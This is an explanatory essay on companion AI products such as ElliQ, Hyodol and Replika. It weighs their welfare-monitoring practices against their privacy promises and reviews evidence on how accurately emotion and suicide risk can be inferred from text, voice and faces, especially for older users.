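# Welfare monitoring and promises not to surveil users in companion AI

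## Companion AI, welfare monitoring and promises not to watch

Companion AI means a chatbot, voice device or robot that people use for ongoing emotional conversation, not only for tasks. Some companies build products for this purpose, while others sell general assistants that some customers use as companions. Either way, the provider accumulates a long record of someone's moods, ailments and family quarrels. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), an analysis of romantic AI platforms, describes such records as "intimate conversational histories that users may experience as private and relational".

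Providers face two expectations about that record. One is welfare monitoring, the automated checking of a user's conversation or behaviour for signs of distress, decline or danger so that a person or system can respond. The other is an anti-surveillance commitment, a provider's promise to limit what it observes, infers, keeps, reads or shares about the user. Many providers accept both, sometimes in the same document.

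### The products, and why anyone monitors

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop robot shaped like a small lamp, with a swivelling head and a separate touch screen. It starts conversations unprompted, asking about sleep, reminding users about medicines and suggesting exercise. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) profiles Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in New York State who has had one for about four years. "It's like you have somebody living with you," he said. Subscriptions start at $40 a month plus a $250 fee, but the user often isn't the one paying, because public programmes give many older people the device free, and Washington State's Medicaid programme began paying for it in 2026.

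Hyodol is a soft doll that acts like a grandchild, made by a South Korean startup of the same name. About 14,500 are in use, according to The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). Some belong to individuals, local governments rent out others, and nursing homes use them too. The doll converses using OpenAI's ChatGPT and scripts that the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, based on interviews with older people. Replika is a companion app for adults and has no physical robot. ChatGPT is a general chatbot that people use for company as well as work.

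South Korea is the clearest example of why a public body would want such a device to monitor its user. In 2024 the country recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths", in which people die alone and are not found for a long time. That was the most since records began in 2017. Some devices that authorities hand out there are meant to detect signs of such a death. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) describes the dolls as a "first line of defense" for carers who cannot be with every client all day. Families have similar reasons. For 404 Media's *I Tested The AI That Calls Your Elderly Parents*, a reporter tried inTouch, a service that telephones an older parent, chats, and then sends the son or daughter a summary with a label such as "bad mood". Providers have their own reason to monitor, because if a user tells the machine about a plan to die, the company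 holds that information whether it wanted it or not.

Ambient assisted living, the field of sensors and software that support older people at home, has long produced reports of falls, inactivity and changed routines. A companion AI can also report what the person says.

How a system responds to what it detects matters as much as the detection. An in-chat response, such as a question or a helpline number, stays between the system and the user. An outward alert is a message about the user to someone else, such as a relative, a carer, a reviewer at the company or the emergency services.

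### Six promises

"We respect your privacy" can mean at least six different things:

1. Not to infer emotion. The provider does no affect inference, which means estimating a person's emotional state from text, voice, face or behaviour.
2. Not to store inferences. Software may pick up distress tonight, but no label or score survives until tomorrow.
3. Not to build a personal baseline, a stored record of how a given user normally talks or behaves, against which software can measure change.
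4. Not to let staff read conversations.
5. Not to tell third parties.
6. Not to use the data for advertising or for training AI models.

A provider can keep one of these promises and break another. For example, software can flag a crisis without any employee reading about it, and an employee can read a conversation without telling the user's family. Two legal concepts are relevant across these promises. Data minimisation is the rule that a company may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Profiling is the automated evaluation of personal aspects of an individual, which in law covers more than keeping a file on someone.

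Companies that make companions for older people rarely offer the first promise, and some advertise the opposite. Hyodol's *AI Ethics Charter* says "We identify the emotional state using a touch sensor" and describes interactions as "continuously monitored", in the same list as a pledge to put privacy first. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) covers any information "derived, learned, or detected" from use of the robot. One example is the user's IADL score, which ElliQ calculates "through natural conversation", according to text beside a picture of a screen for health professionals in The Robot Report. IADL stands for instrumental activities of daily living, such as shopping, cooking and managing medicines. Clinicians use the score to judge whether someone can cope at home, so a user chatting with ElliQ is also being assessed.

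OpenAI comes closest to promising not to infer users' characteristics. The 18 May version of its *US privacy policy* (2026) includes the sentence "We don't process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you." The sentence appears among the disclosures for US state privacy laws, and what it covers depends on what counts as sensitive data and on the purpose of the processing. Elsewhere in the policy, the company reserves the right to prevent misuse by "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" and to estimate users' ages. The sentence does not promise that ChatGPT will never detect a user's sadness.

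The policies limit how long data is stored and offer deletion. Replika keeps text messages for 24 months and voice messages for 12. It keeps the companion's "memories", its diary and the user's preferences for as long as the account exists, and deletes them within 60 days of the account closing. Intuition Robotics keeps personal information for "at least 6 years" after a user stops using the product, although a user who withdraws consent can have it deleted, with exceptions for legal requirements and lawsuits. Neither company calls any of this data a baseline. But people like a companion because it remembers them, and that memory already holds much of what a baseline would need, so a promise not to build one is hard to reconcile with the product.

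The promises about staff restrict who may look. Chai, another companion app, limits access to "specifically authorized staff". Replika describes detecting crises through "automated systems and, where necessary, human review" so that it can show the user safety resources. The response is meant to appear in the chat, but a stranger may read the user's message first. In the same policy, Replika asks users to leave health information out of their conversations, which is odd given that its system looks for messages "suggesting a crisis".

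The widest gap between two statements by one company is between Intuition Robotics' code of AI ethics and its privacy policy, on sharing data with third parties. In the code, the company pledges that its AI "will only share data with explicit and specific permission from the user". *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the code in full; two of its seven authors work for the company, one as its chief executive. The paper describes how the developers debated "the AI's loyalty", including whether a caregiver who had paid for the robot should have a claim on the data, and settled on the user's control. In the privacy policy, however, the company reserves the right to share personal information in an emergency "with or without notice to you", though it accepts no obligation to do so. It may also give a relative or friend health information relevant to that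 person's part in the user's care, without prior authorisation. The code is a set of principles the company "strive[s] to uphold", whereas users must accept the policy to use the robot, so the policy is the better guide to what could happen in an emergency.

A smaller mismatch concerns HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. Intuition Robotics calls itself "HIPAA compliant" on its product page, but according to its policy, the law does not apply to ElliQ and the company uses "best reasonable efforts" to adopt the law's rules.

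Other providers also allow user data to be shared. OpenAI may disclose data to protect the safety of users or the public, and it alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it detects a serious safety concern. Adults have a separate setting, Trusted Contact. The Star reports that Hyodol's users consent in advance to share certain recordings about their sleep, mood, meals and pain with their welfare workers. Hyodol's arrangement is more candid in that it doesn't promise users that nothing will be passed on.

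Providers treat advertising and training differently. Replika says it will "never use or disclose the content of your Replika conversations" for marketing, though it does send Meta and Google details of devices and purchases, subject to consent in some regions and an opt-out in others. It also anonymises "small portions" of messages and uses them to train its safety algorithms and improve the chatbot. Hyodol trains its doll's chatbot on voice recordings. OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user opts out, and it personalises advertisements for people on its Free and Go plans. Search Engine Land reports that advertisers do not see the chats, but that the context of a chat may help to select the advertisement. PPC Land also lists past chats and memory among the signals. On these plans, OpenAI therefore promises not to show conversations to advertisers, but it does not promise to avoid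 using them for advertising.

### The companion and the company

Few people keep six promises in mind while they talk. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed fifteen people who used Replika, Character.AI and similar apps to learn what users do instead. They borrowed a distinction from social media research between horizontal privacy, which concerns whether the other party to a conversation will judge or gossip, and vertical privacy, which concerns the institution that runs the channel and what it does with the data.

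The interviewees felt very safe on the horizontal side, because a companion has no friends in common with its user and, they assumed, nobody to tell. One said of her Replika that "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". They were warier of the company. "It's mostly the company behind it that gives me more privacy concerns," said another. Many withheld photographs or surnames, and several used false names. They also doubted that deleted data was really erased. Yet more than one worried less about the company having too much data than about it losing the data, because they would lose their companion if its history disappeared.

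The two kinds of privacy are easy to confuse with a companion because the partner in the conversation is part of the system that collects the data. Confiding in the companion also means giving information to the company. On a social network, the friend who reads a message and the firm that carries it are separate parties, so a user can trust one and distrust the other. The companion's design adds to the confusion, since a warm tone and a good memory invite the habits people have with friends, and users disclose more personal things over weeks, as they would in a friendship. One participant took more care with ChatGPT, which they called "the very intelligent box that I put information into". Chiu and Foote do not conclude that users are naive, because their interviewees knew about the company. But in the moment of confiding, the comfort was immediate and the risk abstract.

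These findings have limited reach because nobody in the sample was over 44, all were active users, and the researchers had only participants' own accounts of what they did. Older users may well be worse off, because the defences these participants described depend on anonymity. To register an ElliQ, a user must supply a full name, address, date of birth, family members and certain health conditions, so they cannot hide behind a false name. The belief that a companion has nobody to tell is reasonable for Replika but wrong for a device that can notify a caregiver.

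### Ruth

Ruth is an invented user. She is 81, widowed and hard of hearing, and she talks to a voice companion every night. One evening she says she is "ready to go".

She may mean bed, or a visit to her sister that she has packed for. She may be at peace with dying and have no wish to hasten it, or she may intend to kill herself tonight. She may also have misheard the question, or the speech software may have transcribed her answer wrongly.

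A detector has to either flag the sentence or ignore it, and four terms help describe how well it does so. Sensitivity is the share of users in danger whom it flags. Specificity is the share of users not in danger whom it correctly leaves alone, here the people who were only talking about going to bed. The base rate is the share of monitored users who are in danger. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are real cases. A relative who receives the alerts cares most about positive predictive value, which falls when the danger is rare, because even a detector that seldom errs will wrongly flag some of the many ordinary messages about bedtime.

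Suppose the software transcribes Ruth's sentence and scores it for suicide risk. Even if nobody sees the score, computing it already bears on the promise not to infer emotion. That promise can't sensibly cover every inference, because any companion that answers gently has in some sense treated the sentence as sad, and no conversational system could avoid that. But a provider can promise not to compute a separate label or score that it might later act on. The companion may not need one to respond in the chat, since asking "Ready to go where?" could clarify what Ruth meant.

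If the provider logs the score with the date, it has stored an inference. Ruth's remark about bedtime may then stay on record for years as an entry about suicide. Both Intuition Robotics and Replika allow for personal data to pass to whoever acquires the company.

The system would need a personal baseline to tell whether the phrase is out of character for Ruth, including how long she talks on an ordinary evening and how often she mentions her husband. The baseline might show that she says "ready to go" every night at ten, which would prevent a false alarm. The promise not to keep a record therefore makes the system less accurate, and its mistakes could harm Ruth herself.

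An employee who listened to the clip might immediately tell from Ruth's tone that she was joking, but would also hear whatever else she said that evening, which would break the promise about staff. Alerting her daughter would break the promise about third parties. The alert could save Ruth's life if she is in danger, but if she is not, she will learn that the companion reports on her and may be more guarded the next time she has something serious to say.

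The recording can still be useful to the company after that evening. Engineers could use it to train the detector, which might help the next person who uses the same phrase. An advertising system that draws on the context of chats could respond to the same three words by showing ads for funeral plans or luggage.

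## How emotional states are inferred, and how accurately

Software that scores Ruth's "ready to go" could be estimating how she feels at that moment, whether she has a condition such as depression, or whether she is about to harm herself. A label like the "bad mood" that inTouch sends to a user's children doesn't show which of these was estimated. An emotion may pass in minutes, and the person's own report is the best evidence of it. Depression lasts for weeks, and clinicians diagnose it by interview; questionnaires are a cheaper approximation. The risk of self-harm concerns the next few hours or days, and only later events can confirm it. A widow may cry every evening without being depressed, someone who has decided to die may sound calm, and most depressed people are not about to attempt suicide.

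Systems that infer emotional states all work in much the same way. They capture a signal, turn it into numbers (features) and pass those to a model, which returns a label or a score. Developers train the model on some labelled examples and test it on others. Nobody can observe an inner state directly, so the labels come from a stand-in, such as an onlooker's opinion, a questionnaire, an interview or the instructions given to an actor. An accuracy figure measures the model's agreement with that stand-in.

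### Text

The simplest text detectors use a lexicon, a list that scores words for pleasantness or marks them as related to suicide, and they average the scores or count the marked words. A classifier converts a message into an embedding, a string of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together, and learns from examples which embeddings are associated with risk. A large language model can work without special training. A developer gives it the message, some of the surrounding conversation and a written instruction, and it returns a label. The label treated as correct usually comes from people who read the message afterwards, not from the person who wrote it.

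Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, compared two of these methods on text that 22 teenagers had typed on their own phones. Staff labelled 171,468 entries and found that 749 of them (0.44%) related to suicide. A lexicon the team built around teenage slang found 86% of those entries, as did GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model. Both methods did not flag more than 98% of the unrelated entries. But only 57% of the entries the lexicon flagged, and 36% of those GPT-4o mini flagged, were related to suicide.

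Those figures are for finding a topic. To see how often the topic meant danger, staff read all 8,247 entries that the lexicon had flagged in a larger group, and just over half were about suicide. Of these, the researchers estimate that 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms" (short for "kill myself"). Only 14.5% expressed the writer's own genuine, current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. When asked to pick out genuine and current cases, GPT-4o mini found 65% of them, and 34% of its picks were right.

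A newer model with better instructions would probably improve on that, but it would not solve a deeper problem. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which kinds of suicidal language, if any, predict an attempt in the following days. Some people in acute crisis may type nothing about it, and someone who is joking may still be vulnerable.

The closest thing to a test in ordinary use is a company's audit of its own product. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for the company. An auditing language model flagged conversations that mentioned suicide or self-harm, and clinicians read a random sample of 600 without knowing its results. The clinicians found such talk in six conversations. The model had flagged all six,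 along with five that contained neither, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.2%. With only six cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

Ash also has a live safety classifier that works from embeddings. Among all 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. They did not check the ones it had caught, so its sensitivity can't be calculated from the audit. In 77 of the 80, however, the chatbot had given the user crisis resources in its ordinary reply. This is some evidence that a companion could respond well to Ruth without computing a separate score, at least if its makers designed it for such conversations.

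### Voice

A voice carries words as well as pitch, pace, loudness and pauses. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of information to predict depression scores from recorded telephone calls between members of a US health plan and their case managers. Software separated the two speakers and transcribed them. One model then processed the sound of the member's voice, another processed the transcript of both speakers, and a weighted sum of the two outputs gave the predicted score.

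The model's estimates were checked against the member's score on the PHQ-8, a set of eight questions about symptoms of depression, scored from 0 to 24. The case manager had asked these questions aloud during the same call, so annotators had to mask that part of the recording to keep the model from using the answers.

On 671 calls that the developers had held back, sensitivity and specificity were both 72% at the usual cut-off of ten points. The predicted score was wrong by 4.06 points on average, and a severity band is about five points wide. The setting probably helped, because about 84% of these calls were with mental health case managers, licensed professionals whose side of the conversation was also in the transcript. Casual conversation with a companion doll provides less evidence of a person's emotional state. In the 110 calls with other kinds of case manager, a measure of agreement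 between predicted and actual scores fell from 0.55 to 0.46, though that group is small. Mistakes in separating the speakers interfered with the masking of the questionnaire, which may have affected the results.

The longer version of the questionnaire, the PHQ-9, has a ninth question about thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Karlin and colleagues left it out because they were working with old recordings and nobody could follow up a worrying answer. The model therefore had no answers about suicide to learn from, and its 72% figure does not measure how well it detects risk of suicide or self-harm.

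A tool that uses only the sound of the voice reached similar figures. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) trained Kintsugi Voice on 10,442 people and tested it on another 4,456. Its sensitivity was 71.3% and its specificity 73.5%. The participants were volunteers from social media, who received five dollars for completing the PHQ-9 and answering "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds. Three of the five authors work for the tool's maker.

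Those two percentages leave out 920 people, a fifth of the test group, for whom the tool returned "Further Evaluation Recommended" instead of a yes or no. That output makes sense in a doctor's surgery, where someone can do the evaluation, but a companion at home would still need some way of handling those people. The volunteers were also unusual, since just over 45% of them scored as depressed, while about 8.6% of Americans have a major depressive episode. Results differed by age and sex, with a sensitivity of 74% for women and 59% for men. Mazur and colleagues cite a sensitivity and specificity of about 88% for the PHQ-9 itself in screening for depression, so the tool learned to match an imperfect measure.

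Neither tool estimates how a person feels at a given moment. Research on momentary emotion in speech has mostly used controlled recordings, often of actors, according to the thesis *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026). Speakers in RAVDESS, a widely used set, act their emotions, so it may miss the complexity of real speech, according to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026). In a set like this, the right answer is the emotion the actor was supposed to portray.

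A newer collection, MSP-Podcast, uses natural speech from podcasts, and at least five people label each clip. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) reports that the organisers of a competition built on the collection exclude clips from the test set when the labellers cannot agree on an emotion. Competitors are therefore scored only on speech that listeners found clear enough to agree on, while a companion AI also has to handle the rest.

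Lei, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating speech biomarkers and large language models for adolescent suicide risk detection*, recorded 1,223 people aged 10 to 18 from 47 schools and checked the models' predictions of suicide risk against a structured psychiatric interview, the MINI-KID. When participants introduced themselves, the best single model was correct 75.5% of the time, and a vote among three models was correct 80.8% of the time. On the nine other speaking tasks, such as describing a happy moment or naming animals, the same approach was correct between 57% and 68% of the time. Accuracy could therefore depend heavily on the prompt, and a conversation with a companion AI may not resemble a self-introduction.

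Accuracy also depended on which measure the team treated as the right answer. When they replaced the interview with a questionnaire on suicidal thoughts, the single model's accuracy on self-introductions fell to 70.3%. The team had classed 53.4% of the participants as at current risk using the interview, and found suicidal thoughts in 40.4% using the questionnaire. Both are respectable measures of closely related things, yet the detector was less accurate on the second. There is much less reason to expect a detector that scores well on sadness or depression to do as well on suicide risk.

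Lei and colleagues then retuned their models for recordings that 460 other pupils made on a phone app, and reached 77.9% accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 361 of the pupils were not at risk, so a program that labelled everyone "no risk" would be right 78.5% of the time. The models had still learned something useful, since their macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to performance on the at-risk and not-at-risk groups, was 0.719, against about 0.44 for that program.

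### Faces, and whether expressions reveal emotion

A facial emotion recognition system takes frames from a camera, locates the face, measures movements such as a lowered brow or a raised lip corner, and assigns a label such as "angry" or "sad". This approach owes much to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued from cross-cultural research that happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise each have a universally recognisable expression. *From seeing to showing*, a review of the field, suggests that the theory's long dominance helped steer researchers towards studying how people perceive expressions and away from how they produce them. Much of the evidence is therefore about what viewers think a face means.

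Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues challenged the theory that facial expressions reveal emotions in 2019, after reviewing more than 1,000 published findings. The Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, lists four conditions that they think an expression must meet before anyone can infer an emotion from it. The expression must be reliable, so that angry people usually scowl, for example, and specific, so that people rarely scowl when they are not angry. The pattern must also generalise across people and situations, and independent evidence must show that the person actually felt the emotion.

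The reliability and specificity conditions correspond closely to a detector's sensitivity and specificity, and scowling is a poor indicator of anger by both measures. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett estimates that people scowl on about 25% of the occasions when they are angry. At other times they cry, smile or widen their eyes. A program that equated scowls with anger would therefore miss about three-quarters of cases, and it would also mislabel people who scowl because they are concentrating.

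A follow-up in 2021, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of thirteen emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency. Sadness, which a companion's provider would most want to detect, was not among them. Viewers also judged the same faces differently once they knew the scenario. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples of emotions that may have no distinctive facial expression.

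Defenders of emotional inference can accept most of this. They reply that nobody needs to rely on a face alone, because inferences improve when a system also has information about the situation, several signals and the person's own words. This is compatible with Barrett's argument that the same facial movement means different things in different circumstances. Whether the extra information helps enough is an empirical question.

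### PAIR, a companion checked against its users

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the reply. Users tell PAIR, an experimental companion, about something that has happened to them. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then works through a series of prompts based on appraisal theory, the view that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, including whether they can control it. The model then estimates valence (how pleasant the feeling is), arousal (how worked up or calm the person is) and dominance (how much in control they feel) on nine-point scales.

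PAIR had plenty of context. Each user gave an interview at the start and rated one event for calibration. After each evening session, the system updated a memory of up to 150 words covering recurring themes, recent corrections and the previous four days. Users also rated their own feelings on the same scales, without seeing PAIR's estimates, and these ratings were treated as the correct answers.

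Nineteen American adults aged 18 to 33 completed the 14 days, producing 1,093 sessions. PAIR's estimates of valence were off by an average of 1.20 points and had a correlation of 0.68 with the users' ratings (1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none). The average error was 1.30 for dominance, with a correlation of 0.54, and 1.65 for arousal, with a correlation of only 0.24. When the researchers reduced the scales to high or low, PAIR was right about valence in 78% of sessions (52% by chance) and about arousal in 62% (55% by chance).

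Context improved the valence estimates. A word list applied to the same descriptions was wrong by 1.68 points on average, and the language model without the appraisal prompts was wrong by 1.33. Most of the gain therefore came from processing the description as a whole, and a smaller part came from the appraisal prompts. Many participants also said the companion had identified feelings they had not named. These results support the reply to Barrett when the question is whether someone feels good or bad.

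A system can identify an emotion but misjudge its intensity. One participant found that PAIR took her emotions as "way too extreme", and another distinguished venting from actually being angry. A monitor that detects that Ruth is unhappy, but not whether she is mildly wistful or frantic, lacks much of the information needed to choose a response.

Tone of voice might help with intensity, but PAIR could not test this because its system converts the user's speech to text before making any inference, which removes the tone. The paper's full title includes the word "multimodal", and the system replies with a modulated voice, coloured light and an animated avatar. Recordings made by Lei and colleagues suggest that combining signals sometimes helps, although they were used to assess suicide risk, not emotion. On self-introductions, sound alone gave 72.0% accuracy, text alone 68.4% and the two together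 75.5%. When participants had to think of alternative uses for something, the combination (57.1%) did no better than sound alone (57.6%).

PAIR's valence error did not fall reliably over the two-week study, even as its memory filled with material about each person. A provider therefore can't assume that keeping a longer history of its users will produce better estimates. Memory may still help inference, since the study never tested PAIR without it and two weeks is short. Users' ratings of how well the companion understood them were judgments of the conversation and bore little relation to the accuracy of its estimates, so a user's feeling understood is not evidence that the stored score is right.

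PAIR's participants were young, mostly familiar with AI, and not receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment. The study did not measure depression or suicide risk, and Quan and colleagues keep the system's everyday support separate from crisis response.

### Patterns of use

A provider can also infer a user's emotional state without processing what the user says. Its servers record when a user talks, how often, for how long and how quickly they reply. Software can summarise these records as averages or as departures from the user's baseline, and a model can learn to associate the summaries with a mood score or a diagnosis. Greene's 2020 report for the Partnership on AI, *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence*, lists message frequency and speed of reply among the signals that developers were trying to connect with emotion.

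One pattern can have several causes. PAIR's users wrote about 3.4% less each day in their opening descriptions, which adds up to roughly a third over the two weeks. A monitor designed to detect withdrawal might have flagged them. In interviews, one participant said they had learned to use as few words as possible, and another had begun to wait for the companion's follow-up questions. A third participant was withdrawing, but from PAIR, because its advice had become repetitive. Over the same period, users rated the companion as more helpful.

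In the phone study by Bloom and colleagues, text was most likely to be flagged as suicide-related between midnight and 6 am. That finding describes groups of at-risk teenagers, and the study did not test time of day as a detector. Many people are awake at 3 am for other reasons. Neither study reports sensitivity or specificity for usage patterns alone, so a provider relying on those patterns would have little idea of its error rate.

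### Why results are worse outside the test

PAIR's researchers could ask users how they felt, but most datasets of emotional text rely on labels from strangers. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how closely those labels match what writers report. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 28 categories (27 emotions and "neutral") each of their own posts expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts.

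Agreement with the writers was low to fair. The models averaged 0.40 on the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of labels that were correct and has a maximum of 1. People who shared the writer's age group, sex and race scored 0.32, and people who differed on at least two of those scored 0.28. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and picking from 28 categories is harder than telling good feelings from bad. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but they often disagreed with the writers. A developer who checks one model's labels against another's could therefore find high agreement even when the labels don't match what the writers felt. For grief and sadness, human annotators from the writer's own group did as well as the models or better.

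Some tests are too small or too artificial. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) used 125 synthetic journal entries, which allowed control over severity and wording but contained no real patient's language. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a crisis detector on 40 Reddit posts. The detector scored perfectly on the ten posts that involved one type of imminent harm and recognised all ten that involved no crisis. However, it also labelled three posts describing a crisis as "no crisis", so only 77% of the posts with that label belonged there. These three errors were missed crises, although the paper interprets the result as a slight tendency towards false alarms, which it considers the safer error.

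Real users also joke, quote and make things up. The suicide-related phrases that Bloom's staff found included lines from games, references to films and the teenagers' own poems and lyrics. On companion apps, a character's despair may be part of a role-play that the user is enjoying. Other users hide what they mean. One person using Ash described a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of risk, with red meaning "about to do it". When this person later used only the symbols, the safety classifier did not respond, though someone who had seen the earlier explanation would have understood them.

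Emotional states are harder to infer in long conversations, even when nobody is hiding anything. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three community mental health support workers to write scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. Each scenario contained five cues, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well", within 21 messages about everyday tasks. The cues either all appeared in the last message or were spread through the conversation. The support workers wanted almost the same response in both cases.

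Across more than 7,400 conversations, six models responded less well when distress cues were spread out. GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the cues came together and 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3 fell from 41% to 3%, and Claude Opus 5 from 97% to 87%. The researchers scored replies, so a model might have detected the distress but still carried on with the task. They also tested the models without the extra safety software and memory that a finished product may have, and their scripts were short compared with months of nightly conversation.

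In *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 conversations by clinicians and crisis counsellors, models scored 68.5% on exchanges with several turns and 74.2% on single messages, a smaller gap of the same kind. The paper could not explain the difference because clinicians who labelled the conversations turn by turn did not agree reliably enough for their labels to be used. If experts cannot agree on when a conversation becomes worrying, developers have no reliable labels for training a detector.

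Experts do not reliably recognise danger even when they meet the person. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their final contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

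## Why older users are misread

Ruth is 81, but several of the tests described above used teenagers or young adults. Software built on such data can report distress that she does not feel (a false positive) or miss distress that she does feel (a false negative). Old age produces both kinds of error, sometimes from the same cause.

### Faces

*Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (Kim, Bryant and colleagues, 2021) tested four commercial systems (Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft Face and Sighthound) on photographs of 171 adults posing six expressions. Every system did best on young adults and worst on people aged 69 to 80, for whom no system exceeded 68% accuracy. *Female, white, 27?* (Pahl, Rieger and colleagues, 2022) found that age was the strongest bias in two other algorithms, which did best on people under 34.

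In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five freely available models on the photographs Kim and colleagues had used. The models were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on older faces than on young ones. Their errors depended on which collection of internet photographs they had been trained on, AffectNet or RAF-DB. The table shows the change in accuracy from young to older faces, in percentage points, for human raters and the models when both chose among the same six expressions.

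| Expression | AffectNet models | RAF-DB models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

The AffectNet models misread 62% of older people's neutral faces as sad or angry. A resting face is usually neutral, so a companion with a camera could report distress for much of the day. The RAF-DB models classified neutral faces more accurately but missed fear, disgust and anger, which would produce false negatives. Two of the designs had both an AffectNet and a RAF-DB version, so a provider that changes only the training photographs may swap one kind of error for the other. The RAF-DB models' confidence scores were also less reliable on older faces, which makes it harder to filter out doubtful cases.

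Wrinkles are an obvious possible explanation for these errors. Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, found that three other models also mistook older neutral faces for sad or angry ones, and older sad faces for disgusted ones. The models relied on much the same regions (the forehead, the eyes and the corners of the lips) to recognise neutral, sad and angry faces, and the researchers suspect that lines and folds there resemble a frown. Wang considers this explanation contradicted, because a simple program that used only the positions of points on the face, with no information about skin texture, still lost 8.3 points on older faces, about as much as human raters did. But that program measured movement away from each person's own neutral photograph and classified only emotional expressions, so wrinkles could still explain why models misread neutral older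 faces, which is the error that matters most here.

Developers can correct much of the age gap, whatever its cause. Wang retrained only the final layer of each model, the part that turns measurements into a label, on photographs of 36 older people, and the gap shrank to about four points or less. Gaya-Morey and colleagues gave under-represented ages more weight during training, and in their best model the gap in F1 score between younger adults and older people fell from 0.092 to 0.038.

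Developers often lack the photographs to do this, or even the means to notice the problem. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021) found any information about age in only 24 of the datasets it examined. In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025), Borre, Wold and colleagues cite a count in which just five of 92 datasets included people aged 65 or over. Researchers face the same shortage. Kim, Gaya-Morey and Wang all took their older faces from one database, so their agreement rests on 57 older people posing in a studio, and spontaneous expressions may differ. *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (2025) found large differences between individuals, so a system that reads older users well on average could still misread someone whose face is unusual.

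Parkinson's disease is harder to correct for because it often weakens facial movements, a symptom called hypomimia or masking. According to *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease*, peers and clinicians perceive people with more severe masking as more depressed, anxious or bored, regardless of what they feel. In an experiment described in *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment*, patients watching funny videos showed less facial expression than healthy people but reported about as much amusement.

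A detector that treats a flat face as low mood will produce false positives in people with Parkinson's. Ignoring their flat faces would cause it to miss real depression, which is also common among them, according to *Automated Computer Vision Assessment of Hypomimia in Parkinson Disease*. Often nobody will know that a user's face needs to be read differently. In people with one sleep disorder, this loss of expression, called masking, can appear up to ten years before a Parkinson's diagnosis, according to *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia*. A detector that compares such a user's face with their own baseline would register it growing slowly flatter, which could easily pass for deepening depression.

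### Voices and transcripts

Voices change with age too. Men's voices often rise in pitch and women's often fall, speech slows, and some people develop a tremor. A detector trained on younger speakers may label a tremor as fear or slow speech as depression. It may also miss real distress in a voice that was already weak.

There is less evidence of age bias in recognizing emotion from voices than from faces. Borre and colleagues asked 12 teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 to 82 to say "It is time to get ready" in a happy, sad, angry or calm voice, in Danish and in English. The model's estimates were not significantly further from the intended emotion for the older group. This is mildly reassuring, but a study with 12 people in each group could detect only a large difference, and all the participants were acting the emotions.

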